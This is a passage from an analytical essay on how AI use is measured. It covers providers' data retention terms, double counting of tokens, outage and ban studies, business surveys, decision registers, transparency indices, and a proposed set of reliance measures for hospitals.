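The developer sees so little because AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that only AWS operates. Developers can't access these accounts or the logs and customer prompts in them. The software firm has the fullest record, since AWS lets its customers log every input and output. But the firm has probably promised its own customers confidentiality, and it has little reason to publish anything.

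### What providers agree not to keep

Contracts limit what a provider can see even when a customer calls its models directly. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and answers from its API for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of those logs, with exceptions such as images that a classifier flags as possible child abuse material.

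OpenAI defines usage statistics and billing information separately from customer content. A hospital with zero data retention therefore still adds to OpenAI's token count but leaves no text to classify. Confidentiality distorts usage-based indices much more than token totals. For example, suppose 3% of the conversations in an index are about health, but the index omits the quarter of all traffic that is confidential. If 12% of that confidential traffic is about health, the true share is 5.25%.

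A provider that stores prompts may also lack permission to use them for research. OpenAI says it uses its monitoring logs to enforce its policies and prevent harm, and customers who accept that purpose haven't necessarily agreed to have their prompts included in usage statistics.

On Bedrock, whether AWS keeps prompts and answers depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores none for some models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. For the newer Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps them for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, because Anthropic requires human review. AWS doesn't pass them on to Anthropic.

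These terms changed twice in a few months. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 on every platform, including cloud services. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* described a setting that let AWS share customers' data with model developers, which customers had to turn on to use certain models. Securosis objected in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* that regulated companies used Bedrock because developers never saw their data.

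Anthropic then dropped its data retention requirement in response to complaints from business customers, Willing (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The replacement combines automated safety monitoring with the option for customers to hold the monitoring data themselves. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Sharing data with developers has since become an unused legacy setting on Bedrock.

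When a cloud company resells a model, the model's developer can sometimes still see the traffic. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* stated that OpenAI had no access to prompts sent to its models through Microsoft's cloud. But when Microsoft's Foundry sells Claude, Anthropic runs the model on infrastructure it manages, according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site. Microsoft handles customer identity and billing. Two hiring tools that use models bought through the same Foundry account could therefore send CVs to different companies.

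The next table shows how the software firm's choice of contract affects who holds the CVs after the model has scored them, not counting any copies the firm and the employer keep. It also shows whether the requests could appear in the two main usage indices.

| Model and route | Who holds the CVs | In a published index? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, default terms | OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | Not in the individual Signals data |
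| OpenAI's API, zero data retention | Nobody, with few exceptions | Not in the individual Signals data |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nobody | Not in Anthropic's index |
| Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | Not in Anthropic's index |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Depends on Anthropic's agreement | Probably not in Anthropic's index |
| Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic directly, standard terms | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Possibly in Anthropic's index |

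Only use through the last route is clearly counted in an index, because Anthropic's index includes the API it sells directly, while OpenAI's individual data cover only ChatGPT. OpenAI's Enterprise Signals sort company use by industry and business function, but when a garden centre uses software to handle applicants, the software firm that pays for the tokens is in a different industry and is using them for a different function.

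### Requests without context

Even a provider that reads the whole request may not learn what it is for. The hiring tool might, for example, remove names and dates to reduce bias and send only a paragraph of work history, with the instruction to rate its relevance to retail management from 1 to 5. A low rating may keep the applicant from getting the job. A careers adviser could send exactly the same words to find out whether a client's CV needs improving.

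The name on the account doesn't help much, because the software firm may serve 900 employers through a single account, and the provider bills the firm. OpenAI's records can include profiles of end users who access its services directly, such as a customer's own staff. The applicant isn't one of them, since she only uploaded a file to a garden centre's website.

Anthropic's data show some of this embedded use indirectly. Office and administrative tasks rose by three percentage points between August and November 2025, to 13% of API records. Anthropic takes this as a sign that businesses increasingly automate routine work such as email, document processing and scheduling. That seems right, but the share doesn't measure how important the tasks are, since an automated email could be a reminder about a staff lunch or a refusal of an insurance claim.

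### Customers with a trillion tokens

The largest API customers are mostly companies that put models into products for other people. In 2025 a slide from an OpenAI event circulated on X, naming 30 customers that had each used more than a trillion tokens. The first 21 in HackerNoon's alphabetical list of them, from Abridge to Read AI, all offer products or services to people outside the company. They include the job site Indeed, the legal software company Harvey, the language app Duolingo and OpenRouter itself.

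HackerNoon attributes each company's high use to what its product does, but it doesn't have the companies' records. Some of the tokens may come from the companies' own programmers rather than their products. The list also can't show what share of all AI use passes through intermediaries, because it covers only large API customers and leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly.

Google reports how many of its cloud customers use large volumes of tokens, but doesn't name them. Nearly 150 had each processed about a trillion tokens in the year to October 2025, according to CRN Asia's *Google’s CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users*. The number had passed 375 by May 2026, Pichai said, and was close to 500 by July.

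The number of customers above the threshold rose 3.3-fold in nine months, while Google's API rate rose 3.1-fold between the same announcements. When everyone's use grows, more customers pass a fixed threshold, so the count is weak evidence of whether more companies have become unusually heavy users. Agents that reread their history could also push a customer past the threshold without any new product.

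The thresholds do give a minimum volume. In April 2026 Pichai reported 330 customers above one trillion tokens in the past year, 35 of them above ten trillion. Together they must have used at least

35 × 10 + 295 × 1 = 645 trillion tokens

in the year, nearly as much as Google's whole API processed in a month at April's rate. The true figure could be several times higher, since a customer with nine trillion tokens counts as one in this sum.

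It isn't clear how many of these customers are intermediaries. In July Pichai mentioned that HSBC uses Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for companies, in wealth management, Macy's uses it for shopping, and Bell Canada uses it for dealing with customers. He didn't say whether any of them had passed a trillion tokens. A bank's AI might summarize research for its advisers or help decide what they recommend to clients, and you couldn't tell which from the token count.

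Wong and colleagues separate tokens that an organization's own staff use from tokens that its products' users generate. Their index of token efficiency, described earlier, covers only the first kind. To include the second, they would have needed billing data from companies' live products, which they couldn't get.

### Patients, buyers and sellers

Abridge, listed first by HackerNoon, records conversations between doctors and patients and turns them into structured medical notes. Thousands of clinicians use it. The doctor starts the recording, and the software writes the prompt. If the model leaves out a patient's childhood reaction to penicillin, the next doctor may prescribe the drug. The harmed patient's visit would appear in AI usage data only as a few thousand tokens on a software company's account.

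Providers' records could reveal some of these mistakes but not others. OpenAI keeps no monitoring logs for its transcription service, but it can keep a text request to write up the transcript in its logs for 30 days. If a notes product used both, a reviewer with access to the logs could find that the note had left out the mention of penicillin. But if the transcription had turned "I can't take penicillin" into "I can take penicillin", the note would match the transcript, and the reviewer could find the mistake only by checking the recording or asking the patient.

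In customer service, many people write to an AI they didn't choose, and they may not know which model answers. Decagon's bots, which run on OpenAI's models, handle millions of conversations for companies such as Duolingo, Notion and Substack. They answer questions, resolve problems and pass some cases to staff. A customer who types "I want my money back" supplies part of the prompt, but Decagon and its client decide what the bot may offer.

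Disputes between buyers and sellers are a clearer case of AI affecting people who never prompt it. Mercado Libre, a Latin American online marketplace, built a system on GPT-4o and other models that already resolved 10% of its mediation cases, HackerNoon reported. The system was on course to mediate disputes worth $450 million a year. If the average dispute involved $45, that would be ten million disputes a year, each with a buyer and a seller. At 5,000 tokens per dispute, they would use 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the amount that puts a company on OpenAI's list.

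The average dispute and the tokens per dispute are assumptions, but ten times as many tokens per dispute would still bring the total to only half a trillion.

### How one trillion tokens become three

Adding up companies' token totals can also overstate use, because several companies may count the same tokens. Suppose apps send a trillion tokens through a router, which forwards them to a model on a cloud. The router and the cloud each report a trillion, and the model's developer does too if it counts tokens that the cloud sells for it. The three totals then add up to three trillion.

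OpenRouter is on OpenAI's list, which shows that such overlaps exist. A request for an OpenAI model sent through OpenRouter can count toward both OpenRouter's published volume and OpenAI's total. If the app that sent the request also publishes its token use, the same tokens appear a third time.

Without knowing the overlap, an analyst can only give a range. Suppose a router reports 2 trillion tokens, a cloud 5 trillion and a developer 8 trillion. If all the router's tokens went through the cloud to that developer's models, and the developer counted everything the cloud sold, the true total is 8 trillion. If nothing overlaps, it is 15 trillion. The range is

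max(T₁, T₂, T₃) ≤ true total ≤ T₁ + T₂ + T₃

provided everyone counts tokens in the same way, including cached ones.

Counting tokens only where the model runs would avoid double counting, because each token of an answer is generated only once, even if the request passes through five companies. AWS would count the tokens for Claude on Bedrock, and Anthropic would count them for Claude in Foundry. Routers and app makers would publish their volumes separately to show how requests travel, and those volumes would not be added to the total. Organizations that run open-weight models on their own servers would also have to report.

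Lists of large customers have a similar flaw. OpenRouter is one name on OpenAI's list but represents millions of accounts, and a company that uses both GPT and Gemini heavily could be counted in both OpenAI's 30 and Google's 500.

### Staff who use AI without their employer's approval

The garden centres' recruiter might find the hiring tool slow and paste twenty CVs into her own ChatGPT account instead. The provider can then see this use, but her employer can't. Her messages could appear as work use in OpenAI's individual data, which excludes requests from the official tool, even though that tool is used to decide far more applications.

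People often use personal accounts for work. About 46% of the conversations in Anthropic's November 2025 sample, which came from accounts that people can open without an employer, were for work. The share that was work done without an employer's approval can't be higher than that, and is probably much lower. A self-employed plumber needs nobody's permission to have Claude write an invoice, and many employers allow personal accounts or pay for them.

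Usage records rarely identify a person's employer. Wong and colleagues took their data from a public leaderboard of developers' AI use and had to infer affiliations, mainly from the employers people declared. Of their 39 organizations, 20 had only one account. A single account can't show whether the developer's colleagues use AI, or whether the company knows that the developer does.

Surveys of companies and surveys of workers can give very different results. If 300 people in a firm of 1,000 used the approved assistant and another 200 used their own accounts, a manager who knew only about the approved assistant would report 30% adoption. A survey of the staff would find 50% if everyone answered honestly, but workers who break company rules by using their own accounts have a reason to hide it.

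Both surveys could miss AI built into software the firm already has, because a worker who reads an AI summary in that software every morning may well answer that she doesn't use AI. The note-taking service Notion, for example, uses AI to summarize pages and answer questions across a company's documents. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, bought an AI search assistant to build into its products.

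One person's use of AI can also affect others. Read AI, for example, summarizes conversations on Zoom and Google Meet. If one of eight people in a meeting connects it without asking, a survey might count one unapproved user, but the summary also covers what the other seven said, and their manager may later use it to judge them.

### People affected per token

For a single product, the number of people affected per token is easy to estimate. If a case takes t tokens and involves n people, a million tokens affect

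1,000,000 · n / t

people, counting someone again each time a new case involves them. The table applies this to uses from this and earlier sections. The token figures are assumptions, except for the programming task, where 4.17 million is a measured average.

| Use | Tokens per case | People per case | People per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a patient by urgency | 500 | 1 | 2,000 |
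| Scoring a job applicant | 2,050 | 1 | 488 |
| Settling a dispute between buyer and seller | 5,000 | 2 | 400 |
| Writing a note about a doctor's appointment | 5,000 | 1 | 200 |
| An agent's programming task | 4.17 million | 1 | 0.24 |

The figure in the last row depends heavily on where one stops counting. If the agent repairs a payroll program that pays 10,000 people, the figure becomes about 2,400 per million tokens, the highest in the table. Calculating an average for a total like Google's would require knowing what all that code does.

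The count also depends on what "affected" means. The model scored all 400 applicants, which gives 488 people per million tokens. Suppose that, without the tool, the recruiter would have picked six of the same ten people for interview. Then the tool changed the immediate outcome for eight applicants, four who gained an interview and four who lost one, or about 10 per million tokens. The smaller number is closer to what most people worry about, but the employer could find it only by having a recruiter choose from the same applications without seeing the scores.

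The software firm is the best source for the larger number because it has both the token counts and the applications. It could publish the ratio without revealing any CVs. AWS has the token counts but would have to guess the number of applicants from the number of requests, because the tool might score one CV per request or twenty.

Only the software firm could also notice that the same woman had applied to 15 of the 900 employers it serves and ranked near the bottom each time. Each employer would have a record of one unsuccessful applicant. Anthropic would have no record of her, and AWS would have at most 15 requests, which it deletes within a month.

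## Evidence that can fill the gaps

Researchers can use evidence other than AI companies' counts to test the four premises behind inferring reliance from token volumes. Outages and bans show how people manage without AI, which is evidence about how much they depend on it. Surveys capture some of the use that providers can't see, and records of decisions can show how much people delegate to AI.

### When ChatGPT goes down

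Most outage studies look at share trading, because exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight major ChatGPT outages from 2023, which lasted between 18 minutes and four hours, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. They found that American trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level, but only after about half an hour. Investors were therefore probably using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders.

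Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 and compared each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Trading by private investors fell 5.6% during the outages. The paper also offers a rare test of monoculture outside the laboratory. If many investors get similar advice from one model, share prices should move together less when that model is down. The strongest common pattern in prices across the market explained 17.0% of price variation on the comparison days and 11.4% during outages.

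This evidence is suggestive, but some of the effects look too large for the proposed cause. The market-wide part of volatility fell by 27.5%, a lot to attribute to a 5.6% drop in private investors' trading. With only 21 outages, unusual news on a few comparison days could have skewed the results. Xiaoxue He also had no data on individual accounts, so we can't tell whether the people who stopped trading were ChatGPT users.

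Researchers also disagree about which investors rely on ChatGPT most. Cheng and colleagues found larger declines during outages for shares held by institutions that trade often. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which also used outages, found that AI raised returns for hedge funds but not for other investment companies. But *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (WashU Olin, 2025) reported that individual investors' trades had followed the tone of AI-written analysis since ChatGPT's release and stopped doing so during outages.

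*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles 5,868 incidents at 30 providers from 2025 and 2026 and matches them with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records the release of a trading program and the trades it makes. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs was about a third lower than usual. It was a third lower again two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already running traded as before.

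People seem to rely on AI to write these programs but not to run them. But the programs have to react within milliseconds, which is too fast for a language model, so they could hardly have depended on one. A hospital that calls a model for every patient could depend on it in daily operation.

Wu also cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the staff kept up their faster pace, apparently because they had learned from it. An analyst who had only their token counts from before the outage would have concluded that they depended on the assistant.

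A recorded incident doesn't always cut users off. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents in language-model services at Microsoft, many of which operators resolved by rerouting traffic or adding capacity. If some people kept their access during an incident, comparing trading or coding before and after it will understate the effect of losing access.

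### Italy's ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from the start of April 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It covers the four working days before the ban and the four after it began. Less experienced Italian users became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days without ChatGPT. Experienced ones did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs.

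*Beyond Code* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for the same ban. Novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned, while more experienced programmers showed no significant change.

The length of the studies may explain part of this conflict. A novice who stops pasting in faulty code may get more done for four days and then run into problems she can't solve alone. The choice of outcome matters too. An earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found a drop in software releases on the first two working days, but no systematic effect on total activity among users affiliated with an organization. Because the results are so sensitive to study design, the ban is poor evidence on whether novices depended on ChatGPT.

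During Italy's ChatGPT ban, people could reach the chatbot through a VPN, which hides a user's location, and they still had GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard. Kreitmeir and Raschky stress that they measured the loss of ChatGPT, not of all AI coding tools. Even so, investors seem to have taken the ban seriously. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse than those in less exposed firms. That gap seems far too large to reflect the loss of one chatbot for one month, so investors may have feared a longer or wider ban.

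### Disruption and dependence

A short outage can make people's lasting dependence on AI look larger than it is, because they have no time to adjust, or smaller, because they expect the service to return and can wait for it. Suppose a shop's AI answers 600 customer emails a day. During a four-hour outage, 100 emails wait, and the AI clears them that evening, so the shop hardly seems to need it. If the AI never came back, the shop would fall 600 emails further behind every day until it hired someone.

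A newspaper that uses AI to lay out its pages an hour before printing could lose a whole edition to a two-hour outage. Yet its designers might do the job just as well by hand within a month. The Ethereum programmers seem more like the shop than the newspaper, since the rebound on the third day suggests they mostly postponed their releases.

A somewhat longer withdrawal shows more about how people adapt. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten frequent users in South Korea who were asked to work for four days without language models and keep a diary. Participants put off or dropped tasks and accepted lower standards. One stopped polishing her English emails to professors. Some turned to other people and found them more helpful than the model.

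The study had ten participants, most of them students, so it can't show how common these reactions are. It probably also missed the most dependent users. One participant said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

Outages and bans also rarely come with records of individual tasks, a limitation that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes in natural experiments generally. Researchers can see that output fell without knowing what people had delegated. To test whether delegated work indicates dependence, they would need data on both delegation and output for the same people.

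### Asking firms and workers

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023. Its survey goes out every two weeks and draws on a sample of 1.2 million businesses (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note). The bureau first asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed this wording to "in any of its business functions".

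The share of firms answering yes rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization. Under the old question, the share had grown by 3.9 percentage points in a year, or about 0.7 points every two months. The new wording probably accounts for most of the other 6.6 points of the increase. A furniture maker that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements would have answered no in September and yes in November.

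Analysts can't correct for the break by multiplying the old figures by a constant, because the size of the jump differed between sectors. Allen found that it was 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, where firms presumably use AI more in the office than on the production line.

The share on the new question ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It reached about 22% in July.

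Other American surveys give much higher numbers because they count different things.

| Survey, late 2025 | Who answers | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

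Allen attributes most of the differences to firm size. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, so a survey that weights firms by employees gives them far more influence. But firm size can't be the whole explanation, because the U.S. Census Bureau found AI use in only 37% of these large firms. Weighting its results by employees would give a figure well below 78%, unless the very largest firms are far above that average. Executives may also count small trials that other respondents ignore, or feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI.

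In Denmark, researchers can link survey answers to official records. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked them to study AI chatbots and found that most employers in the occupations most exposed to AI had adopted chatbots. They found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Employers had reorganized tasks rather than cut working time. This is some evidence against the kind of dependence that arises when a firm no longer has the people to do the work, but it mostly predates the rapid growth of agents.

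Surveys are best at testing whether the counted usage is representative of all usage, because they can include people who run a model on their own laptop or use a personal account at work. They can test dependence only if they include questions about it. The U.S. Census Bureau could ask firms whether they could maintain their output with their current staff if AI were unavailable for three months. It asked extra AI questions from November 2025 to February 2026, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The answers would be guesses, but a firm that had dismissed its translators would probably guess differently from one that had kept them.

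### Why adoption grows more slowly than tokens

The share of American firms using AI rose by about a fifth between December 2025 and July 2026. Google's API rate roughly tripled between October and July. Both can be right, because

T = F · a · q

where T is the number of tokens firms use, F the number of firms, a the share that use AI, and q the average number of tokens per adopting firm. If a rises from 18% to 22%, F stays the same and T grows 3.1-fold, q must have grown about 2.5-fold. Google's customers aren't all American, so this is only an illustration.

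The survey counts a firm once, whether its receptionist asks a chatbot one question or its programmers run agents all night. Tokens per firm can also keep rising after the adoption rate reaches its maximum of 100%.

Asking people how often they use AI is of limited help. In November 2025, 12% of American workers used generative AI every day, about a third more than a year earlier. Allen reports that the share using it at all had grown at nearly the same pace. OpenRouter's monthly volume grew almost 12-fold between January and December 2025. A daily user could be a teacher who asks one question or a programmer who runs six agents. Asking which tasks people hand over to AI, and whether they check the results, would better distinguish these users.

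### Registers and audits of decisions

A register of automated decisions lists the systems an organization uses to make or prepare decisions about people. The Dutch and British governments publish such registers for public bodies. An entry can state which decision a system affects and who is responsible for it.

To measure delegation, a register also needs numbers. A council's entry might state that AI ranks applications for disabled parking permits and that an officer makes the final decision. This describes the rule but not what the officer does in practice. The council would also need to report how many applications it decides each month and how often the officer departs from the AI's recommendation.

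Even then, a low rate of changes is ambiguous. If officers change 2% of recommendations, the AI may be very good or the officers may not be checking its recommendations. An audit can help distinguish these cases. Suppose an auditor draws 400 past applications at random and has experienced officers decide them without seeing the AI's recommendation. If they disagree with the AI in 12% of cases, with a margin of error of about three points, the council's officers are accepting many recommendations that colleagues would have rejected. Some of the experienced officers may be wrong, so the auditor should also check how often they disagree with one another.

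At ten minutes per application, the audit takes about 67 hours of work. A large council could spare the staff time every year, but a village couldn't.

### Making companies report use

Registers and audits depend on what the organizations that use AI know, and those organizations may not know which model runs inside a product they bought. Only providers and hosts can report volumes by model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers' disclosures on 100 yes-or-no indicators, five of which concern usage data, such as the amount, type and location of use.

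Companies scored 25% on average on those five criteria. None gave detailed usage statistics for its main model. Google scored zero despite publishing token totals, presumably because one total for all its products doesn't show how much people use a particular model. Anthropic met three of the five. Alibaba and DeepSeek met none, which matters because China may account for a large part of the world's tokens. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also notes that American companies differ from others in how they disclose usage.

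Writer, which sells AI to businesses, met all five, and IBM met four. But a developer can earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the company that has it. Writer and IBM both said they lacked data from their customers on how much their models are used and for what. A developer can therefore score highly without telling the public any more about the use of its models.

The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues see this as a loss of transparency, but part of the fall occurred because 55 of the indicators were new and they had made others stricter. The drop in the number of companies submitting reports, from 14 to seven, is clearer evidence of that loss.

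Lawmakers have taken up transparency more generally. According to Wan and colleagues, the index's first edition influenced the EU's AI Act and the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, mainly concerns safety plans and serious incidents. A law designed to measure use could instead require large hosts to report tokens every quarter, by model and customer industry, with cached tokens listed separately.

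Companies would object on grounds of privacy, trade secrets and cost. The privacy risk is small for broad totals but real for small groups. If only one clinic in a district uses an AI for psychiatric patients, the figure for psychiatric use in that district would reveal that clinic's usage. Statistical offices already face this problem with other business data and can withhold figures for small groups.

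The objection about trade secrets is stronger, because quarterly token counts by model and industry would show competitors where a company is gaining customers. Companies could send the figures in confidence to a statistical office, which could publish only market-wide totals. The public would then be unable to compare suppliers, though regulators still could.

How much work reporting takes depends on what a law requires. One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report. But hosts already count tokens for billing, so reporting volumes should take little extra work. Counting decisions is hard for hosts because they don't know which requests lead to one. Hospitals, banks and employers should do that counting, and it makes sense to start where mistakes do the most harm.

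### A set of measures for hospitals

Suppose a health authority wants to know how much ten hospitals rely on AI to sort emergency patients by urgency. It could collect four measures.

| Question | What to count | Who counts | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Patients whose AI rating takes effect without a nurse's assessment | Hospitals, from patient records | Monthly |
| Shared models | Each underlying model's share of ratings, and errors the systems share on the same test cases | Health authority, with suppliers | Shares quarterly, tests yearly |
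| Checking | Deliberately wrong ratings that nurses notice in simulated cases | Independent auditor | Twice a year |
| Ability to continue | Nurses' accuracy and patients' waiting times without AI | Hospitals, with the auditor present | Short drill quarterly, six-week trial yearly |

Suppose the hospitals see 60,000 emergency patients a month, and the AI's rating takes effect without a nurse's assessment for 36,000 of them, so delegation is 60%. The auditor gives nurses 100 simulated patients with wrong ratings, and they notice 70 of the errors. If the AI is wrong about 4% of real patients, 1,440 errors a month take effect among the patients no nurse assesses, and nurses miss another 288 among the 24,000 they assess. The authority would prevent more harm by having nurses see more patients than by training them to check better. Nurses may be more alert in a simulation than on a real night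 shift, so 288 is probably too low.

Hospitals couldn't discover on their own which products run on the same model, but suppliers could disclose it. Suppose three products handle 50%, 30% and 20% of the ratings. The Herfindahl index of concentration is 0.38, equivalent to 2.6 equal suppliers. If suppliers disclose that the two largest products share a model, the index rises to 0.68, or about 1.5 equal suppliers.

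The six-week trial comes closest to the withdrawal test. One emergency department at a time would go back to sorting patients by hand, while the AI kept running where the nurses couldn't see it. To protect patients, a senior doctor would watch the AI's ratings and step in if it flagged a danger the nurses had missed. The auditor would compare the AI's ratings with the nurses' own ratings of the same patients, before any correction by the doctor. If nurses rate 84% of patients correctly by the sixth week and the AI 93%, dependence is about nine patients in 100.

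A trial in one hospital doesn't show whether all ten hospitals could find extra staff at the same time. So each hospital should list the extra staff it would call in, and the authority should compare the lists once a year. If all ten plan to hire the same 30 agency nurses, most couldn't get the staff they need.
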